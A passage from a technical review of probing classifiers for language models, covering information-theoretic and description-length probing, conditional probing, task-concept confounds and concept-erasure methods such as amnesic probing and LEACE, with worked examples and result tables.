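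Pimentel and colleagues estimated gains for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. One control used fastText, a set of word vectors derived from large amounts of text. The other began with a random vector for each word and adjusted it while the probe trained. Four of the languages show the range of results for parts of speech, in bits:

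| Language | Uncertainty about the tag | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain over fastText | Left with learned vectors | Gain over learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.57 | 0.99 |

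BERT did better than fastText at part-of-speech tagging in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the tag's entropy. It did better in all eleven on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, but the largest gain was 12% and five were below 5%. The researchers concluded that most of the information needed to tag a word is in the word itself, which makes part of speech a poor test of whether a network has learned syntax.

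The true gain $G$ can't be negative, because extra information never increases uncertainty. Negative estimates arise because the estimated gain is the true gain plus the control probe's error minus the BERT probe's error. In Turkish, the BERT probe's error must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's.

The two controls show how large these errors can be. Both identify the word, so perfect probes would leave the same uncertainty about the tag with either one (unless two words shared a vector). In Tamil, the probes left 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with random vectors. This 1.10-bit difference is larger than BERT's gain over either control. With only 6,329 training words, a probe that started from random vectors could learn little about rare words, while fastText already placed similar words close together. The experiment therefore mainly measured how easily a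 probe could learn the tags, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves called for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

### The dispute over memorisation

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or has learned the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. They argued that if a probe can learn to predict tags from the activations, the activations contain information about tags, however the probe extracts it.

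They also objected to penalising memorisation. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, so choosing a probe for high selectivity means choosing one that memorises badly, even though people have to memorise words to learn a language. The more complex probe sometimes mistook names like "Systems" for plurals, but it made fewer mistakes overall, so they thought the simpler probe was more likely to mislead.

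*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gave the best reply. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, even though a reader without the key can't work out the topic. Mutual information puts no limit on the computation used to extract the answer, including breaking the code. A network's layers do useful work when they make a property easy to extract, so a measure that ignores this is wrong for studying networks.

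This reply is convincing because later layers can't do unlimited work either. If the next step in a network is a linear map, a property that takes a large classifier to extract is of little immediate use to it. But the reply only shows that researchers must restrict the probe. It doesn't show that selectivity is the right way to choose the restriction, and it leaves the objection to random labels untouched. (On that point the two camps may be closer than they seemed. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent, provided the control is random.)

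Two members of the original group soon revised their position. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, observe that the earlier argument assumes a probe that has learned the true distribution, which no finite dataset guarantees. They replace it with a learner that starts from prior beliefs and updates them on $N$ labelled examples, $d_N$. The information available to this learner is

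$$I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = \mathrm{H}_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - \mathrm{H}_\theta(Y \mid R, d_N),$$

where each term is the learner's average loss on real data. Processing can increase this quantity, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies.

The information can also be negative. Suppose two unrelated variables each take two equally likely values, and the learner wrongly assigns a probability of 2/3 to their matching. Its average loss when predicting the first variable rises from 1 bit to $\tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac32 + \tfrac12 \log_2 3 \approx 1.085$ bits when it uses the second variable, so the information is about −0.085 bits. Similarly, on real text with very little labelled data, the learner predicted tags less well from BERT's activations than from the tag frequencies alone.

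### The cost of describing the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use the length of a message to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Alice and Bob both have the activations for $n$ words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Bob doesn't have a trained probe, so the message has to include the bits needed to convey one, on top of $-\log_2 p$ bits for each label to which the probe gives probability $p$.

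The online code avoids sending the probe's weights by having Bob train it too. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with a code that treats all $K$ possible labels as equally likely. Both then fit identical probes to those labels, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They refit their probes on everything sent so far and continue in this way until the data run out. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}} \mid r_{t_i+1}, \dots, r_{t_{i+1}}\big),$$

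where $r$ stands for activations, $\theta_i$ for the weights fitted to the first $t_i$ labels, and $t_m = n$. In the experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled with each new block.

For example, suppose there are eight labels of two kinds, sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first two labels always take 2 bits in total. If a probe gives every later label a probability of 0.9, the other six take 0.9 bits in total, and the whole message takes 2.9 bits. Another probe might give the third and fourth labels a probability of 0.5 each and the last four 0.7 each, so that the message takes 6.1 bits. Both probes might become equally accurate with enough data, but the second needs more examples and so has the longer code.

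Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with the random labels of Hewitt and Liang and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the kind that had shown low selectivity:

| Activations | Accuracy: real / random labels | Online code in kilobits: real / random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

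On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but encoding the random labels took nearly twice as many bits. On the first layer, the real labels took about a tenth of a bit per word and the random ones more than half a bit. The researchers also tried ten probe sizes. On the embeddings, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random labels, but the code was always shorter for the real labels. The ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while the ranking by code length did not.

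A second method, the variational code, counts the description length of the probe's weights and removes units that the probe doesn't need. It gave code lengths similar to those from the first method. For real tags on the model's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for random labels. Researchers therefore don't have to choose the probe's size by hand, which resolves part of the dispute over simple and complex probes.

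But description length doesn't detect an input confound. A probe needs very few examples to learn to predict clause endings from punctuation, so the code will be short. A short code indicates a simple relation between activations and labels, and confounded relations are often the simplest.

The comparison with untrained networks shows how much of the saving can come from context without any learned grammar. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. On another set of part-of-speech labels, the online code took 462 kilobits for the embeddings, 294 for the random first layer and 192 for the trained one. Random mixing of neighbouring words therefore saved 168 kilobits, compared with 270 for the trained layer. The random network's gain was less than half of the trained one's when measured by compression ratio, which the researchers preferred, but it was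 substantial on either scale.

### Giving the probe the current word

A more direct way to deal with the input confound is to supply the current word to the probe and count only what the activations add. Hewitt and colleagues call this conditional probing. It builds on a measure called $\mathcal{V}$-information, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any of these probes can achieve:

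$$\mathrm{H}_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(R)[Y]\big].$$

Here $f(R)[Y]$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. If $\mathcal{V}$ contained every possible function, this would be ordinary conditional entropy. With a restricted set, processing can make a property more accessible, as decrypting a document does for its reader. The conditional version compares uncertainty with and without the activations when a baseline $B$ is available in both cases:

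$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to Y \mid B) = \mathrm{H}_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid B) - \mathrm{H}_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid B, R).$$

The researcher trains two probes of the same form. One receives the baseline joined to the activations, and the other receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates how much the activations add to the baseline. For an input confound, the natural baseline is the embedding of the current token, because the network computes it from that token alone. The estimate then excludes whatever the probe could already predict from the embedding.

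A small artificial example shows what the measure rewards. Two texts each contain eight words to be tagged, four of them "dogs" and four "run". The only context that matters is whether the previous word is "the":

| Word | Previous word | Tag | Count in text A | Count in text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | the | noun | 2 | 2 |
| dogs | another word | noun | 2 | 2 |
| run | the | noun | 0 | 2 |
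| run | another word | verb | 4 | 2 |

In text A, each word has only one tag. Suppose the activations record both the current word and the previous one. A probe will be 100% accurate, and since half the words are nouns, it obtains one bit of information about the tag. But the current word alone leaves no uncertainty about the tag, so the conditional information is $0 - 0 = 0$. Text A has no cases that distinguish a network with a concept of nouns from one that only recognises words. Both would score zero, so the score doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

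In text B, two occurrences of "run" become nouns, so six of the eight words are nouns and the tag's entropy is 0.81 bits. Someone who sees only the current word knows the tag for "dogs" but has to guess it for "run", which leaves an average of $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ bits of uncertainty. The activations remove this uncertainty, so the conditional information is 0.5 bits. Even a linear probe can learn the rule, since a word is a noun if it is "dogs" or follows "the".

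The example also shows why training separate probes on the activations and the baseline, then subtracting their results, can miss information. Suppose a different network's activations record only the previous word. In text B, every word right after "the" is a noun, and the other four words are half nouns and half verbs, so these activations also leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the tag. Subtraction therefore gives a gain of zero. Conditional probing gives a gain of 0.5 bits, because the current and previous words together determine every tag. Hewitt and colleagues designed the method for layers that have lost information about the word but kept information about its context.

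### Parts of speech in the deeper layers

They tested linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT. The older comparison and conditional probing give different pictures of how part-of-speech information changes through RoBERTa's twelve layers. All figures are in bits, and the gains follow from the published losses:

| Layer | Left with this layer alone | Gain by subtraction | Left with this layer and the embedding | Conditional gain |
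|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.219 | 0.109 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.207 | 0.108 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.116 | 0.219 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the gain measured by subtraction falls by 0.044 bits, while the conditional gain falls by only 0.007. So most of the information that the later layers seem to lose was already in the embedding, and the part that depends on context remains accessible almost to the last layer. This matches what Hewitt and Liang had suspected about ELMo, where the advantage of the first layer over the second shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 once the probe has the embedding. The differences between RoBERTa's layers also shrink for dependency labels, though less, and the baseline doesn't change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

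Some of these gains may not come from context. A linear probe can't extract everything an embedding reveals about its word, and on RoBERTa's embeddings it tagged only 90.8% of words correctly. If the first layer merely rearranged the embedding so that a linear probe could find each word's usual tag more easily, conditional probing would count the improvement as a gain. A stricter baseline would give the probe a separate input for every word in the vocabulary, but the probe would then need far more labelled data to learn the tags of rare words.

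### When the neighbours supply the answer

In text B, the previous word accounts for the entire conditional gain. A network could achieve it by keeping a copy of that word, without representing nouns or verbs at all. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, investigated how far BERT and ELMo keep such copies. They trained probes with 64 hidden units to identify words up to three places away, choosing among 8,282 words. The best accuracies in per cent were:

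| Word to identify | BERT's embeddings or ELMo's embeddings | ELMo, first layer | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | about 6–12 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Next | about 6–12 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Two places away | about 6–12 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three places away | about 6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

They regard these as cautious estimates of what a probe could use, because a probe that can't identify the exact neighbouring word may still recover a similar one, which is often just as good for tagging.

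From this they formulated the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its task solely from the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that anyone claiming to have found linguistic structure should first be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines don't allow this. Random word vectors and random labels test only memorisation. Context-free embeddings contain no information about neighbouring words, so the hypothesis already predicts that contextual representations will beat them. Untrained networks mix in neighbouring words, but a trained network may outperform them only because it preserves those words in a more useful form.

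Conditional probing on the current word's embedding has the same gap, but its definition allows the baseline to include the neighbouring words' embeddings too. The method then measures only what the activations add to all of these embeddings together. How far to extend the baseline is a matter of judgement. If it contained the entire sentence and the probe could be any function, every gain would be zero by the data-processing inequality.

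Kunz and Kuhlmann also question a popular account of how BERT works. Probes for part of speech do best on early layers and probes for sentence structure on middle ones, which resembles the order of steps in older language-processing software. But a probe identified a word's immediate neighbours most easily in layers 2 and 3, and words two places away in layer 6. Since part-of-speech tagging depends mostly on close neighbours and sentence structure on more distant ones, the same pattern could arise from the information each layer retains about surrounding words. They offer this as an alternative explanation and did not test it directly.

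The hypothesis may set too high a standard, because human annotators also use the surrounding words to decide whether "run" is a noun. The important question is whether the network had already combined those words into something like a part of speech or the probe did so. Kunz and Kuhlmann see a continuum between these cases and doubt that probing can show where a network falls on it.

Restricting the probe didn't resolve the question in their experiments. If BERT's sixth layer encoded grammatical relations explicitly, its advantage over the embeddings should be greatest when the probe has few examples. But the probe did better with the embeddings when it had up to 1,024 examples for dependency labels, and up to 512 for deciding which word depends on which. The researchers suspect that probes learn easy cases first, such as "the", which are simplest to recognise from the embeddings.

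Even the length of the vector affected how fast a probe learned. ELMo's word embeddings had half as many numbers as its first layer and did worse at every training size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the doubled embeddings did better than the first layer for training sets of up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, the copy made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%), and the first layer reached 85.7%. An online code is shorter when the probe learns faster, so vector length could also distort comparisons of code length between models with different numbers of units. Voita and Titov avoided this problem in their tests on random labels, where all three sets of activations had 1,024 numbers per word.

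### What later work kept

Description-length probing is still in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both describe such a probe and credit Voita and Titov with solving the problems of plain accuracy. The method does address memorisation, but a probe can still find the input token or the training objective instead of the concept.

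The disagreement over simple and complex probes has mostly ended in compromise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) cites both sides and uses a probe with one hidden layer of 50 units. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains a linear and a non-linear probe on every layer to predict a word's base form and its inflection, and uses the difference between their results to judge whether the network encodes each property linearly. This approach treats the form of the probe as a hypothesis about the activations, much as Hewitt and colleagues recommend.

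The idea of measuring a probe's advantage over the text itself has also spread beyond grammar, for example to Braun's test for whether a model was trained on particular questions. He cites an earlier probe for the same purpose that reached an AUROC of 69.8% on a benchmark whose two sets of passages came from different periods. Other researchers had shown that a classifier could separate such sets well without access to the model. On sets without a difference in date, the probing method scored 54.0% and 51.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The models in that test were trained on the passages only once or twice, so weaker memorization may explain part of the drop. Braun's own correction is a subtraction, so it is closer to the older comparison than to conditional probing.

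Even a carefully chosen baseline may not help with the objective confound. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) explains the success of linear probes by the words that a context makes likely. In "traveled to Jordan", other place names would also fit, and these words mostly carry the label "location". A probe can therefore classify "Jordan" correctly by using the network's predictions of which words fit. Because "Jordan" can also be a person's name, the probe would show a real gain over the word's embedding, but that gain would come from the word prediction that the network was trained to do.

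## 2020 to 2022: properties that come with the training task

Next-token prediction depends on so many things that researchers can hardly vary it independently of a linguistic concept. A network trained on a labelled task is easier to study because they can choose examples to control how often the task label and the concept occur together. Using such networks, researchers found that a probe can detect a concept the network doesn't represent, because the concept can be predicted from the task label, and can also detect a concept the task doesn't need.

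### When the task label gives the concept away

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, 2022) trained a network on sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Contradictions in this dataset often contain words such as "nobody", "never" or "nothing", so the presence of a negation word (the concept) partly predicts the task label.

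Let $T$ be the task label and $C$ the concept label, each either 1 or −1. Their correlation parameter is the share of examples on which the two agree,

$$\kappa = \Pr(T = C).$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$ neither label helps to predict the other, and at $\kappa = 1$ they are identical.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise contradictions, using only examples without negation words. Since negation never varied, it couldn't help predict the answer, and they called the result a "clean" classifier. They then froze the network and fitted probes for negation on datasets with different values of $\kappa$, which they set by changing the proportion of examples on which the labels agreed. They did the same in an artificial task, where the network was trained to detect whether a sentence contained number words such as "fifteen". The concept there was sentence length, which they increased by adding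 the word "pad" ten times.

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the probes scored about 50%, which correctly suggested that the concept was absent. Their accuracy rose with $\kappa$, although the network was the same. A probe that recovers the task label instead of negation is right whenever $T = C$, so its accuracy is exactly $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.9$ it would score 90%, which many researchers would accept as evidence that the network represents negation. In another test, the activations did contain the concept, and the probe scored about 94.5% at $\kappa = 0.5$. This score also rose with $\kappa$, so the confound produces false findings and also inflates the scores behind correct ones.

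To measure the problem, Kumar and colleagues look only at the examples on which the labels disagree. If $A$ is the probe's accuracy on these examples, and $A^*$ is the accuracy of a comparison probe fitted to data with a single task label, the spuriousness score is

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{A}{A^*}\right|.$$

Suppose the task and concept labels agree on 900 of 1,000 examples. A probe that gets 96% of those right and 36% of the other 100 is 90% accurate overall. If the comparison probe gets 90% of the disagreeing examples right, the spuriousness score is $1 - 0.36/0.90 = 0.6$. In the experiments, the probes' scores rose with $\kappa$. The researchers define the same score for task classifiers, with the two labels swapped. Computing the score requires both labels and enough examples on which they disagree, so it can't be computed when task and concept always coincide.

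### Why a probe mixes two features when one would do

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for a concept may use information about the task label even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Under mild conditions, a logistic regression that trains for long enough on perfectly separable data converges to the same solution. In a small example with two activations, $m$ follows the task and $p$ follows the concept:

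| Task feature $m$ | Concept feature $p$ | Concept label | Distance from boundary, probe uses $p$ | Distance from boundary, probe uses $m + p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The sign of $p$ alone always gives the correct label. But the probe that adds $m$ keeps every example at least 1.41 from the boundary instead of 1, so the fitting procedure selects it. That probe then mislabels new examples such as $m = 1$, $p = -0.5$, where the sum is positive but the concept label is −1.

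In general, the probe gives some weight to the task feature if that feature also separates the concept labels among the examples closest to the clean boundary. A correlation in just a few difficult examples is therefore enough to make the probe use the task feature. The theorem assumes that task and concept occupy separate activations and that the data are centred at zero. Real networks may not meet these conditions, and the researchers did not impose them in their experiments.

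### Concepts that the task does not need

A probe's finding can also be correct about the activations but misleading about the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a network encodes a property such as tense because the task requires it. They too used MultiNLI, in which the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

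They built control datasets in which a property never varies. For tense, they kept only the pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past, which left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. A network trained on these pairs can't use tense to choose between answers, because every sentence has the same tense. Another dataset contained only singular subjects, and a third only singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI, then probed both sets of networks on separate sentences where the property did vary. The words that carried the property differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorising words couldn't explain the scores.

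These are the probe accuracies, in per cent, for an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%. One version started from GloVe embeddings, which come from earlier training on a large body of text, and the other from random ones:

| Property | GloVe: property varied in training | GloVe: property constant | Random: property varied in training | Random: property constant |
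|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes scored almost the same whether or not the task could use the property. Their scores depended much more on the embeddings, which suggests that a large part of the usual score comes from the task that produced the embeddings. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a probe on a network with pretrained embeddings examines the results of two training tasks at once. Even with random embeddings, the probes did better than guessing, and they again did about equally well whether or not the property had varied.

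A few sentences with the wrong value probably remained in the control, because the automatic rules for tense and number agreed with the reference labels only 88% to 89% of the time. The experiment shows that the probe would score about the same if networks trained on all of MultiNLI ignored tense, but it doesn't show that they do ignore it.

A simpler task removes the doubt about labels. The network read two strings of letters and had to classify whether they began with the same letter, $a$ or $b$. In one version, the researchers inserted a $c$ at a random later position in half of the strings. The $c$ had no relation to the answer, yet a probe could detect its presence from the activations with accuracy well above chance. Training does not particularly push a network with spare capacity to discard irrelevant input. Networks with fewer hidden units did equally well on the task but retained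 less information about the $c$.

This makes the "clean" networks of Kumar and colleagues harder to interpret, because keeping a property constant in training evidently doesn't erase it from the activations. Their probes scored about 50% when task and concept were uncorrelated. However, the probes in their removal experiments on RoBERTa made only one pass through the data before each step, at the very low learning rate of 0.00001. A probe trained this way may find only the most prominent feature, which after fine-tuning would be the task label. The 50% may therefore mean that negation was present but hard to find, though the rise in accuracy with $\kappa$ would still come from the task.

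### Testing use by deleting the property

If accuracy doesn't reveal whether a network uses a property, researchers can delete the property from the activations and see whether the output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT, which learns to predict words hidden behind a mask. They deleted information with iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). For a property with two values, it works as follows:

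1. Fit a linear probe. Its list of weights, $w_1$, is a direction in the space of activations.
2. Remove the part of every activation vector $h$ that lies along this direction, $h' = h - \dfrac{w_1 \cdot h}{\|w_1\|^2}\,w_1$. Now $w_1 \cdot h' = 0$ for every word, so this probe gives them all the same answer.
3. Fit a new probe to the changed activations. It can often still predict the property, because several directions may each carry part of the information.
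4. Remove the new direction too, and repeat until the latest probe does no better than always giving the most common label.

Each round removes more directions for a property with more values. In the experiments on BERT, it removed one per label. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the changed activations to the rest of the network.

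Any large deletion may harm the output, whatever it removes. Their main control therefore deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random. These are the results for BERT's final layer, which has 768 activations per word, with the words visible in the input:

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Words predicted correctly: intact | Random directions deleted | Property deleted |
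|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The 12-tag result is the most informative. Deleting 264 random directions lowered accuracy by about four points, while deleting the part-of-speech directions lowered it by 32. For grammatical relations, accuracy was close to zero after either deletion, so little can be learned from comparing them. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but deleting them did not lower accuracy.

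Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance ($p = 0.871$). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties a correlation must reach nearly 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The result for phrase boundaries is more direct evidence that a high probing score doesn't mean the model uses the property.

When BERT can see the current word, it mostly has to reproduce its input. The researchers therefore repeated the test with that word masked, which also prevents a probe from recognising the word. Probe accuracy for the 12 tags fell from 92.3% to 84.4%. Deleting the tags reduced correct word predictions from 57.0% to 33.3%, while deleting random directions reduced them only to 54.6%. Deleting phrase boundaries now reduced them by about one point.

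BERT's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. It often predicted content words where grammatical words belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". This pattern is consistent with a loss of part-of-speech information, but also with a loss of information about word frequency, because grammatical words are among the most common in English.

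A second control was meant to address such correlated properties. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network as extra inputs and trained its output layer to use them. With the 12 tags restored, accuracy on visible words rose to 97.3%, although the additional training accounts for some of the increase. Such a recovery shows that the labels are enough to make up for the deletion, but not that the deletion removed only the labelled property, since a label can also stand in for anything closely correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues warn that their probes may rely on arbitrary correlated features and that what they delete only approximates the concept.

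The deletion also removes only information that a linear probe can find. When the researchers deleted the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had evidently recovered most of the property from the information that remained.

### Deleting the task along with the concept

Kumar and colleagues object that this test can indicate that a model uses a concept when it doesn't. The stopping rule causes this error. Suppose the first probe is perfect and deletes only the concept. If $\kappa = 0.9$, the task feature still predicts the concept label with 90% accuracy. The next probe will find it, and the procedure will not stop until it has deleted the task feature too.

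With an imperfect probe, the damage begins in the first round. In the example with two activations, the max-margin probe used $m + p$. Deleting that direction replaces $m$ with $(m - p)/2$ and $p$ with $(p - m)/2$. The first example in the table, $(1, 1)$, becomes $(0, 0)$, and the fourth, $(1, -3)$, becomes $(2, -2)$. Both had the same task feature value, but a task classifier that reads only the first activation now receives 0 in one case and 2 in the other. Its output did not depend on the concept before the deletion, but now it does. A second round would delete the only remaining direction.

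The experiments followed this pattern. The researchers applied nullspace projection to their clean classifiers, which didn't use the concept and so should have lost no accuracy. But on MultiNLI, task accuracy fell to chance for every $\kappa$ above 0.5. In two tasks on Twitter messages, where the concept was the author's gender or race, it fell below 60%. In the artificial task, it eventually fell to 50% at every $\kappa$, including 0.5, and fell faster at higher $\kappa$. Stopping the projection early didn't solve the problem. At $\kappa = 0.8$, by the time accuracy began to drop, a change in sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%.

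Amnesic probing would have led to the conclusion that all these networks used the concept. Deleting random directions as a control does little to prevent this error, because a few random directions in a large space will mostly miss the task feature, and deleting the concept's directions will then seem specifically harmful. A drop in accuracy therefore can't establish that BERT uses parts of speech, though BERT may still use them. This objection is weaker against the finding on phrase boundaries, because deleting too much should make the output worse, and for visible words it didn't.

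Adversarial training has a related weakness. It trains the network and a probe together, and rewards the network for making the probe fail. Kumar and colleagues found that on MultiNLI the probe's accuracy fell only to a level that depended on $\kappa$. Some remaining accuracy is unavoidable if the network keeps a task feature that is correlated with the concept. But the probe can be just as accurate on a network that has kept part of the concept, so its accuracy can't show whether the concept is completely gone. The task classifiers still had spuriousness scores well above zero after adversarial training.

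### Smaller deletions

Part of the damage comes from deleting far more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared removing gender through 35 rounds of nullspace projection with removing it through a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average activations. The single projection blocked linear probes about as well and disturbed the other relations between words less.

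*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. No linear probe can do better than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activations. For a concept with two values, it therefore suffices to delete one direction. Of all the linear ways to do so, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the activations least. With $\mu$ for the average activations, $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix and $s$ for their covariance with the concept label, the formula for two classes is

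$$h' = h - \frac{s^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s}\,s,$$

provided that $\Sigma$ has an inverse.

When the researchers repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 and still left the tags partly predictable. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most in layer 11, whereas nullspace projection had the most in layer 6. In the original study, which subtracted the effect of random directions, the effect of nullspace projection had also peaked in layer 11 for visible words. The layer where a network appears to use a property depends on how researchers delete the property and what they compare the result with.

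The smaller deletions also made it possible to delete a concept from every layer of a language model in turn. In LLaMA 7B, deleting part-of-speech information with LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions had no visible effect. An earlier method, spectral attribute removal, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods block linear probes, so more than half of the increase under the earlier method was avoidable. The researchers note that anyone who had used only the earlier method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

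Neither method removes information that only a non-linear probe can detect. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a non-linear probe to determine what to change, which avoids losing a dimension with every step. But a non-linear probe can still rely on a correlated task feature, so using one doesn't by itself resolve Kumar and colleagues' objection.

### Why a minimal deletion still mixes task and concept

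LEACE prevents needless damage, but it can't treat a correlated task feature as irrelevant, because that feature does help to predict the concept. Suppose the activations are simply $m = T$ and $p = C$, both labels are balanced, and $\kappa = 0.9$. The formula then gives $h' = (m - 0.8p,\ 0)$:

| Task label | Concept label | Share of examples | Remaining activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
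| 1 | −1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

The remaining activation averages 0 for both values of the concept, as intended. But anyone who knows the task label can read off the concept perfectly, since 0.2 and 1.8 are easy to tell apart. Task classification is also less reliable, because nine in ten examples are now only 0.2 from the boundary between the task classes, where a little noise would cause errors.

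He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. With both labels coded as 0 and 1, the covariance between activations and concept splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(H, C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(H, C \mid T)\big] + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Here $q$ is the share of examples with $T = 1$, $\rho_t$ is the share with $C = 1$ among those with $T = t$, and $\mu_t$ is their average activation vector. A deletion that prevents linear probes from detecting the concept over the whole dataset makes the left side zero. If task and concept are associated and the task classes still have different averages, the last term isn't zero, and the covariance within the task classes has to cancel it. So when task and concept are associated, the deletion must either remove the linear signal for the task or leave the concept detectable among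 examples with the same task label. The same holds for SPLINCE, a method designed to preserve the covariance with the task.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, deletes only the differences within each task class. In the example above, it leaves $m$ unchanged and deletes whatever $p$ adds to it. The task label still predicts the concept with 90% accuracy, which is the correct result if the network represented only the task label.

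He and colleagues developed the method to protect privacy in shared medical data. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, classifiers that used only the activations were worse at detecting tubes than a guess from the diagnosis, but tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE also made a linear classifier for the diagnosis less accurate. TC-LEACE recovered most of that accuracy and left about as much information on tubes within each diagnosis as LEACE did. To use this approach in amnesic probing, researchers would have to name the rival property in advance and label it as well.

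### What deletion adds to changing the input

Changing an earlier symbol in the language of digits and parentheses could show what a unit tracked, but not whether later parts of the network used that information. Deletion tests this directly, and it works on ordinary text without requiring researchers to invent a replacement for every word.

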